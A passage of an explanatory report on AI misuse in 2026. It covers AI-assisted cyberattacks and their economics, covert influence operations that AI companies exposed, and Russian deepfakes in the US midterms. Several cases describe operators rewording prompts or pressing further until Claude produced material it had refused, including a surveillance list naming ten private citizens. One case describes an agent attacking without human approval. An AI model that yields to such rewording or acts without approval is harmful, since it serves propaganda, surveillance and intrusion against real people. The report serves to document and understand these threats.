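The missing indicators made the report hard to verify and of little use to defenders outside Anthropic's circle, but their absence isn't evidence that the attack didn't happen. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made a criticism that matters more for measuring uplift. She credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack, but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Klein's figure of a team of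 ten comes closest to answering this, but Klein did not explain how Anthropic arrived at it. Other companies and government agencies have since reported attacks run by AI agents, so little doubt remains that such attacks are possible, but it is still unclear how much labour AI saved in this one.

### How much faster attackers work

One common measure of attackers' speed is the time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that in 2025 the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This is possible because the average includes zero-days, which are flaws attacked before a patch exists. The average doesn't mean that attackers beat the patch every time, and it doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't.

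Attacks can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to another group, which then installs ransomware. The median handover took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to closer cooperation between the groups. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in.

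Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) makes the stronger claim that attackers are using AI to cut the time defenders have to respond from months to hours. This is believable for some flaws, such as those in PaperCut's software, but the announcement doesn't report how many flaws attackers have exploited this quickly or how often AI was the reason.

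The same announcement reported that 31 percent of breaches now begin with a software flaw, making flaws a more common entry point than stolen credentials for the first time in the DBIR's 19 years. CGTN (2026) misreported this as "AI-detected vulnerabilities" overtaking stolen credentials. The 31 percent covers every flaw that attackers exploited, however they found it.

The share was 20 percent a year earlier, and slow patching could explain much of the increase. TechTarget reports that the median organisation had to fix 16 flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers already exploit, up from 11. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers therefore had more openings for longer, whether or not they used AI.

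Attackers also seem to be targeting a wider range of software. CERT-EU, which helps protect the EU's institutions, found that in 2025 attackers targeted 198 of the software products those institutions use, 80 percent more than in 2024. Here too, it's unclear what AI contributed.

Capability tests and demonstrations show what attackers could do with AI. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 an AI tool from the startup XBOW topped leaderboards on sites such as HackerOne, where companies pay people to report flaws. The same year, researchers at New York University used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Guru and colleagues write that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, is nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

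Most attackers were well behind these demonstrations, at least until recently. In February 2026 Google reported that AI had made state-backed groups more productive in late 2025 but had not given them breakthrough capabilities. Nine months later it disclosed exploit_agent, a system that turned patches into attacks without human approval. So the delay between a demonstration and real use may be short, and statistics that end in 2025 are already a poor guide to what attackers can do.

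### Why cheaper attacks can mean more victims

An attack makes financial sense when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff is greater than the cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a criminal has a 2 percent chance of extorting $50,000 from a small company, for an expected return of $1,000. If AI reduces the cost of the attack from above $1,000 to below it, the attack becomes worthwhile even if nothing else changes.

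| Invented example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attack | $5,000 | $200 |
| Expected return | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected profit or loss | $4,000 loss | $800 profit |
| Smallest payoff worth attacking for | $250,000 | $10,000 |

The company has become worth attacking, even though it is no easier to break into and no richer than before. The same is true of every other target with a payoff between $10,000 and $250,000 and a 2 percent chance of success. Small organisations far outnumber large ones, so a fall in the cost of an attack could create many new victims.

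This also makes Klein's point about the human work behind GTG-1002 less reassuring. Suppose a framework costs $50,000 to build and each attack costs another $150 to run. Over 30 targets, the average cost per attack is about $1,817, which is more than the expected return. Over 1,000 targets, it falls to $200. The criminal starts to make a profit at the 59th target, and so has a good reason to keep going.

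Real criminals face other burdens that AI may not reduce as much, such as negotiating with victims, laundering money and risking prison. Payoffs can fall too. Verizon found that 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay, and that the median payment had dropped from $150,000 to $139,875. Better security can also lower the expected return. If the small company cut the criminal's chance of success from 2 percent to 0.3 percent, the expected return would be $150, and even the $200 attack would lose money.

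### Whether more organisations are being hit

The observers best placed to know say that AI was not yet the main problem in 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider it the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and technical failures. Mandiant's investigators see inside victims' networks, but they can't always tell whether an attacker used AI to write a tool beforehand. Intrusions that came from basic failures may still have involved AI, since AI agents also break in with stolen passwords and unpatched flaws.

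Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, its highest number ever. The cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, so the total doesn't cover every breach in the world and depends partly on who sends in data and how much. The data also ends in October 2025, before most of the known attacks by AI agents.

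Government figures are more recent but no easier to compare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives only 80 for the following year, out of 1,831 reports. The 204 and the 80 can't be measuring the same thing, so they don't show that attacks fell. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in April 2026 that the rate had stayed at about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that pace, Britain would have passed 80 well before April.

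The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counted 11,079 incidents one year and 4,875 the next, but *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026* (Hamlaoui, 2026) explains that ENISA had changed its method.

The clearest sign of an increase is that organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, between July and September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Staff at some security firms said they were turning clients away because demand was so high, and NBC News found a similar trend that it attributed to attacks using AI.

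This is better evidence than cases selected by a company, because the reports come from victims across the economy and the regulator has no product to sell. It still doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The previous record was set in 2023, before criminals had capable AI agents, so other factors can clearly cause a surge. Reports of all data incidents, including accidents such as emails sent to the wrong person, also reached a record, which may mean that organisations have become more willing to report them.

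*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He expected the rise because attackers could now use AI to find and exploit old weaknesses on a vast scale, not because AI had created new kinds of attack. The NCSC also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. These are forecasts, and when Horne spoke, software makers were already finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

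### Whether the damage is greater

If AI makes small targets worth attacking, total damage could rise while the average attack becomes less costly. The available figures mostly measure either total damage or the average cost, not both. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports on an IBM study of 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Average costs rose by 18 percent in Germany and 22 percent in South Africa. Because the study included only organisations that had suffered breaches, it can't be used to tell whether breaches became more frequent. It also excluded breaches of more than 115,380 records, although some of the thefts Anthropic described in 2026 involved millions.

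National totals have a different weakness, which is that a few huge attacks can dominate them. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, and the NCSC said the attack contributed to Britain's weak economic growth that quarter. One more or one fewer attack of that size could hide the effect of hundreds of smaller ones. Constantin cites government research that puts the annual cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion, but a single yearly total can't show how much of that cost AI added.

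Verizon found ransomware in 48 percent of breaches, up from 44 percent, but fewer victims paid and the median payment fell. Lower payments don't necessarily mean less damage, because payment figures exclude lost business, repairs and the harm to people whose records the criminals publish.

### What defenders gain

AI also helps the people who write and protect software, because they can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. In a British government trial called Project DROMOS, AI systems searched the government's networks for weaknesses. The trial began as a four-week pilot, but officials extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of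 possible problems, some of them critical.

Britain is also spending £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will fund the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the network as a programme for detection, analysis and response, and Martin reports that the first phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. Both projects are too new to have results.

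The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage, because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. Guru and colleagues also expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, though they think the transition will be difficult.

A patch protects a system only once someone installs it. Until then, attackers can use the patch as a guide to the flaw, as exploit_agent did. A surge of new patches could therefore make a large software company safer but leave a small business more exposed if it has nobody to install them. In the DBIR data, which predate the 2026 surge in patches, organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws known to be under attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

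## How are covert influence campaigns run with AI?

In most of the influence campaigns that AI companies exposed in 2026, people chose the cause, the targets and the message, and used AI for much of the office work, including writing articles, inventing authors, translating posts, building databases and drafting staff manuals. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine of these operations, and OpenAI published several more cases during the year. The people running them worked for governments, state media, advertising firms and an exiled opposition movement, and one worked alone in a rural district of Bangladesh.

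### The production line

Operators often begin with a doctrine file, standing instructions that list the campaign's aims, the claims to repeat, the words to avoid and the sources to use. Because the file stays in the model's memory, several people can produce matching material without knowing one another.

Three Iranian state propaganda bodies, which Anthropic groups as GTG-34001, used Claude heavily for planning. An official body that runs Iran's cultural attachés abroad had Claude draft a nine-part international influence programme and arrangements for the supreme leader's funeral. The operators also turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages and made them appear to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. One operator wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". Anthropic believes this work would otherwise have needed a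 fully staffed office. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the same office's work with and without AI.

The operators then research the people they want to influence. Anthropic found files on voters in each Malaysian constituency, 18 members of the European Parliament, and individual Iranians. The operators had sorted the Iranians by city, age, job, politics and arrest history.

A campaign's messages also need to appear to come from real people. Operators use AI to invent biographies and faces for social media accounts and for the reporters on fake news sites. Some accounts post harmless material before the campaign starts so that they look established.

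Much of the content begins as real news, which the model rewrites with a political slant. Many of the facts may stay true, which makes the result harder to dismiss than an invented story. The operator also doesn't have to pay reporters. The operator publishes the articles on websites that look like local newspapers and shares them from the fake accounts.

The Bangladeshi operator, GTG-54006, relied entirely on invented news. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to ask Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions, all favouring the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. The operator wanted to reach rural supporters with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." The program produced at least 300 false stories through 29 Claude accounts.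 Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the campaign.

Finally, operators hide where the material came from. They tell the model to avoid habits that readers associate with AI, and some delete the long dashes common in chatbot text. OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian news site where deleting the dashes had left a garbled sentence. Operators also remove signs of the sponsor, for example by republishing state media stories without naming the outlet. In a case tied to Russian state media, someone told Claude to drop its warnings that certain claims were unverified, so that the claims would read as established fact.

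### One agency with 70 newsrooms

LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind GTG-54002, largely automated these steps. Each request to Claude specified the same machine-readable format, an exact length, and three or four links to other pages on the site. The format meant software could publish the result directly, and the links were meant to raise the site in search results. The network had 8,913 articles across about 70 websites, an average of roughly 127 per site.

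Besides slanting stories in opposite directions, the agency used Claude to add politics to stories that had none and to move local stories to unrelated countries without their original context. It attributed the articles to journalists who didn't exist. The agency created most of its fake X accounts in June and July 2025, about the same time as the websites.

Automation also made the network easier to expose. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for each region. Independent newsrooms would be very unlikely to do that by chance. The sites also shared hosting behind a single installation, which allowed Anthropic's investigators to connect them to one operator.

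Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict involving the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The network's 318 articles about the DRC mostly supported its government, but they made up less than 4 percent of all its articles. Better evidence is that in the first few weeks, the great majority of the fake personas following the network's accounts had ties to the DRC. Anthropic found no sign that a government directed the work and could not identify a customer, so its conclusion that the agency changed sides to suit whoever was paying is only inferred from the contradictory content.

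Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, so the agency might have done better with more time. But the agency had already produced thousands of articles without finding a way to attract readers.

### Influence for sale

Investigators use the term "influence-as-a-service" for covert political manipulation that companies sell to clients. The client doesn't have to build its own capability and can deny involvement if someone exposes the campaign.

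BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold GTG-84005, a platform aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. The operators loaded it with census data and millions of voter records. They used Claude to build a system for exploiting divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform controlled about a thousand fake X accounts and let users set how many artificial views each target received. It also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse.

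The operators fabricated intelligence dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil-society groups of wrongdoing. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused some of the work, but the operators softened their wording and kept working towards the same result.

The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify them, and a company selling influence has a reason to report large numbers. Anthropic also saw a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, but the request alone doesn't show that he or his staff knew about it.

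The case became a political dispute in Malaysia, partly because the operators had sought a contract with the national communications regulator, the MCMC. Anthropic found no evidence that they got one, and the regulator denied any part in influencing political sentiment (Utusan Malaysia, *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik*, 2026). Politicians demanded an investigation (The Straits Times, *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA*, 2026), and the regulator began reviewing the matter. The government asked Anthropic for information (Tjekdet, *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda*, 2026). As of 23 November, the regulator was still waiting for an answer (Morden, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, 2026).

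A Kenyan marketer, GTG-54004, ran a much simpler business, asking Claude for batches of 50 posts that would look spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed the opposition alliance was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The marketer used the same template to advertise retail brands. People had decided on the messages beforehand, so Claude mostly supplied volume and a natural tone.

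### Borrowed authority

Some campaigns aim at officials, journalists and experts, who are more likely to listen to a respectable source than to a crowd of strangers. Anthropic has high confidence that one of these, GTG-84002, is linked to government officials in the United Arab Emirates. A single operator ran it through an AI persona named "Deadshot", whose doctrine file set out a plan to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The operator funded about 300 social media accounts, published human-rights reports under the copied identity of a real Swiss organisation, and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

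The operator also used Claude to write complete testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, borrowing the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group. Neither speech mentioned the UAE. The operator wanted diplomats to mistake state messaging for the evidence of independent local witnesses. It is unclear whether diplomats ever heard it. Anthropic's summary of trends says the testimony was delivered in a live session, but its fuller account of the case says it could not confirm delivery.

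Russian operators promoted a think tank called the International Burke Institute, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute's website gave an address in Israel and claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

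The copied scholarship lent credibility to the institute's own index of national "sovereignty", which portrayed Russia favorably. Reports based on the index attacked France, Germany and the European Union. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, not to write its articles or country reports. AI therefore played a fairly small part in the campaign, although OpenAI found the rest of it through those posts. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

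Another operation of likely Russian origin, which OpenAI named "No Bell", used an invented scholar called "Dr Manuel Godsin". He supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI found Godsin's byline on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites.

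### Campaigns against individuals

The operators of GTG-84006 used AI to impersonate a real activist. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. The operators told a shared AI agent to study about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and imitate him. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, who could be in danger if the authorities obtained the profiles.

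A ChatGPT user linked to law enforcement in China described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to be Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included complaints from fake foreign residents, accusations that she had far-right sympathies, and posts stirring up anger over US tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

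Very few people saw the campaign. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had no more than four views each, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days. The wider programme also drew little engagement. The user's unit counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3 percent, received over 300 shares or comments.

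Those numbers don't measure the harm to the people targeted. Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone pictures of the dissident Jie Lijian. They claimed to have filed thousands of false complaints against another critic, Hui Bo, and to have posed as US immigration officials to intimidate someone living in America. OpenAI found an X account that had posted an obituary of Jie and confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account, but could not check what happened offline. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on these campaigns in one province, with help from open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. If so, AI was assisting a large workforce rather than replacing it.

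States also use AI to find and monitor critics before acting against them. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but after further prompting it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which can mean interrogation or close monitoring. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria and to translate the recruits' replies as they arrived. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on phone users. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not shut down the system because it runs on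 local models.

Chinese operators have also tried to influence the American debate about AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns. In the first, people who probably worked for a private company with provincial government clients posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In the second, the operators criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. A connected group of accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

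OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres and was a target. But its findings give no reason to dismiss opposition to data centres as Chinese propaganda. The operators took up an existing complaint, often linking to real news stories about power prices, and most of their posts got little or no response. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale.

### How far the campaigns spread

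Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed six categories that investigators can apply using only what they can observe:

1. The campaign stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
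6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases.

| Operation | Category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-54004, Kenyan marketer | One | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| GTG-54002, French agency | Two | Stayed on its own sites and X accounts |
| GTG-84005, Malaysian voter platform | Two | Used several platforms but reached no authentic communities |
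| GTG-84006, MEK-linked network | Two | Spread through the movement's own media and accounts |
| GTG-34001, Iranian state bodies | Three | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried the content |
| GTG-54006, Bangladeshi fake news | Three | Matching videos appeared on several platforms |
| GTG-84002, UAE-directed operation | Three | Ran on several platforms; wider attention unconfirmed |
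| GTG-04001, Central African radio | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| GTG-24015, Russian state-media desks | Not rated | Outlets published and broadcast some of the material |

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. The Bangladeshi videos were rated Three, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The MEK-linked network was rated Two despite having television and satellite radio, because these were its own outlets. The Central African radio station was also part of the operation, so on a strict reading the rating of Four depends on the local news outlets that repeated its material.

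The scale also does not measure persuasion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* describes it as a way to assess campaigns without measuring changes in people's behaviour. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that it works well for campaigns meant to go viral but poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. The UAE-directed operator needed to convince only a few diplomats, and the people imitating the Iranian activist needed to fool only his contacts.

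### Why broadcasters made the difference

According to Anthropic, the campaigns with the widest authentic reach used state media that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator supplied Radio Lengo Songo with daily pro-Russian and anti-French material. The operator also used Claude to write employment contracts demanding loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

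All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) reports that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. In May 2024 the station published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a consultant for an American aid organisation, under a headline calling him an American spy. Other media in the region repeated the accusation. The station could therefore spread a damaging story widely, whether people or AI wrote its scripts.

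A group of workers connected to Russian state media, labelled GTG-24015, used Claude for editorial work. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had it turn local news and polling data into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then repeated the same stories, which made them look independently confirmed. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude for captions and scripts, and at least one piece aired.

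These outlets have large audiences, but Anthropic could not tell how much of their output involved Claude. One matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views. A broadcaster's total audience is therefore a poor guide to how many people saw the AI-written material.

OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven posts with one request. Six different accounts on X published one each. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the posts were not identical, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold gap in views.

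Operators can also get an audience by placing articles in existing news outlets. OpenAI put No Bell at the low end of Category Four because African news sites published its articles, even though its Facebook pages had little impact. It gave the same rating to "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The campaign's articles appeared on Argentine news sites, but its own Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions.

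AI can make an article almost free to write, but the operator still has to pay someone to publish it, which can be expensive. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine* reports, from leaked records of Russian influence campaigns, that monthly spending on published articles often exceeded $300,000. Some journalists and outlets received up to $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya.

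### The forecast of autonomous swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that influence campaigns could become much more automated. One operator could control thousands of AI agents that pose as different people and remember their past conversations. The agents would map a social network, join communities that seemed open to persuasion, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked best. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others hold it, so a crowd of apparently independent agents could make a fringe view look popular. Platforms would also find the agents harder to detect than older bots, which are easier to spot because they post similar things at similar times.

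The researchers say these harms are possible rather than inevitable and depend partly on how platforms are designed and moderated. Their five-part definition of a swarm makes it possible to compare the forecast with the known cases.

| Part of the definition | What investigators have found | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Shared memory files in the MEK-linked network; the UAE-linked "Deadshot" persona | Large numbers of personas that each remember their own conversations |
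| Coordination with varied messages | The French agency's articles, with their tone adjusted by region | Agents that divide the work among themselves |
| Adaptation in real time | Live replies in the activist's name; dashboards counting likes and views | Agents that use audience reactions to redirect a whole campaign |
| Little human oversight | Bangladeshi scripts that produced and scheduled content | A campaign that chooses its own next steps |
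| Use of several platforms | Many of the operations | Nothing |

The MEK-linked network comes closest to the forecast. Its agent kept long-term memory, imitated a particular person and could keep producing content without someone directing each session, but a committee approved material and managers reviewed it. The Bangladeshi operation needed less supervision only because its scripts repeated the same fixed process.

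*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It describes four levels of increasing automation. At the first, people use AI to produce content, and at the second, they direct a set of coordinated fake personas. Most of the 2026 cases fit one of these two levels. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision. At the fourth, which the researchers call speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

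Nobody can rule out that someone is already using open-weight models to run a swarm of AI-controlled accounts that vary enough to escape detection. Small models on ordinary computers can already write short political messages as different personas, although Schroeder and colleagues note that their use in real coordinated campaigns is untested.

The researchers expect people and AI to share the work before fully autonomous swarms appear. AI would draft and translate the messages, and influencers, activists or journalists would choose which ones to post from their own accounts. This could be more effective than most of the campaigns exposed in 2026, because these people already have followers who trust them.

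## How was AI used in the 2026 US midterm elections?

Americans voted on 3 November 2026 to decide which party would control Congress. During the campaign, Russian operators used AI to make false videos about candidates and hid their involvement. American candidates and party groups used AI openly in their advertising, on a far larger scale than in 2024. Some of these advertisements contained deepfakes, but they weren't influence operations because the sponsors didn't hide who they were.

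### A false accusation in Texas

James Talarico, a Democratic state representative and former teacher, ran for the US Senate in Texas against the Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton. In September 2026 someone opened an account on X in the name of one of Talarico's former pupils. The profile gave a location in the United States, but X warned that the user might be disguising their real location.

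On 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, the account posted two videos of a man who appeared to be the former pupil and who falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012. Talarico did teach from 2011 to 2013 at the San Antonio school that the post named, and the former pupil is a real person, so anyone who checked either detail would have found that it was true.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traces how the accusation spread. Fifteen accounts shared the post immediately. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign propaganda at Clemson University, identified them as bots. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings, one of which had advertised for paid partnerships, posted one of the videos. Other users then pasted these posts into replies to politicians and journalists. Alethea, a threat intelligence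 company, counted about 857,000 views for one of the videos within 24 hours.

By Wednesday 21 October, a fact-checker had reached the real former pupil by phone. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that he denied being the man in the video and called it "very bad AI". He said Talarico had been a great teacher who never abused him, and he suspected that someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page. On Wednesday morning, several AI chatbots were repeating the accusation to users who asked about it.

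By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two had taken down their posts. But the video was still spreading. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, found copies online on 27 October, a week after the first post, some with hundreds of shares.

It isn't certain how much of the video AI generated. Lead Stories ran both clips through a detection tool, which rated them 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated. It also noticed that the lips didn't match the sound and the body hardly moved. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor, thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video. Linvill says the group he holds responsible typically films real actors and uses AI to give them someone else's face. The former pupil's denial is better evidence that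 the video is false than any detector score, and it applies whichever method the makers used.

A second video targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and attributed invented claims to a former intern, using her real name and photograph. She told the Associated Press that the claims were completely made up and that they damaged her reputation as well as Brown's. Farid called the video a "fairly low-tech fake", with some sign of AI manipulation.

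### How sure the attribution is

Within a day, Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that had targeted Germany's 2025 election. Linvill and Alethea reached the same conclusion. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Graphika had high confidence in the link, while the Associated Press reports that Linvill judged it "likely".

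Linvill found that accounts spreading the new videos had earlier shared other Storm-1516 material. Storm-1516 had used the same method in 2024, when it spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, through a fake witness shortly before the vote.

Neither clue is conclusive. News organisations had described the method in detail, so someone else could have copied it, and an influencer who sells posts may have more than one customer. But Storm-1516 very likely made the video, because a new account, a set of bots and several known amplifiers all fit the same pattern, and three research groups agree.

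Separate evidence links Storm-1516 to the Russian state. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes the operation as publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence, and files that hackers took from John Mark Dougan's devices also suggest this link. The public evidence supports attributing the operation as a whole to Russia, but it doesn't include an order or a payment for this particular video. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and has previously denied interfering in American elections. US agencies had apparently not publicly named Russia by the eve of the vote, according to Shalev's *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we'll fund out if it worked* (2026).

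### Celebrity deepfakes and inflated view counts

Another Russian network, Matryoshka, had been active for weeks by then. In early September Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities seemed to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *Deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reports that the network's bots posted the clips on X under the logos of real news outlets, along with false accusations against politicians.

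Posts by Russian bots on X showed tens or even hundreds of thousands of views, but Bloomberg's reporters found that many of the views were fake, according to Meduza. A clip could collect up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with hardly any likes or reposts. When real people share a post, its view count climbs unevenly and tails off, and some viewers react. The operators, or someone they paid, had probably used software to inflate the counts, possibly to make the clips look popular to other users or to make the work look successful to whoever was paying for it.

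The Talarico figures are open to the same doubt, but less so. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports the first day's views as "more than 850,000 people", but one user or bot can account for several views. Accounts with established followings did post the Talarico video, and other users reshared it, so much of its audience was probably real. By 23 October, one post about the accusation had passed 1.3 million views. None of these counts measures how many viewers lived in Texas, watched to the end or believed what they saw.

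Whether people outside the network repeat a claim is a better sign of reach than view counts. By that measure, the Talarico video did much better than the celebrity clips, even though some of the clips had seemingly respectable view counts. A few large accounts helped the video spread, much as the reach of the Russian posts in OpenAI's Rybar case depended on who published them.

In September, Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* described another operation, which used fake accounts and manipulated media against candidates in both countries. Linvill told NPR that Russian operators had used the same methods in half a dozen European countries over the previous six months, so the midterms were part of a longer campaign. He thought their main aim was to weaken American support for Ukraine.

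### What lawmakers said about the classified assessment

On 21 October, the day after the Talarico video appeared, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House intelligence committees, spoke to reporters about a classified intelligence report on foreign meddling. They said Russia was using AI tools to spread disinformation and to undermine trust in individual candidates and in the elections as a whole, and that it opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine.

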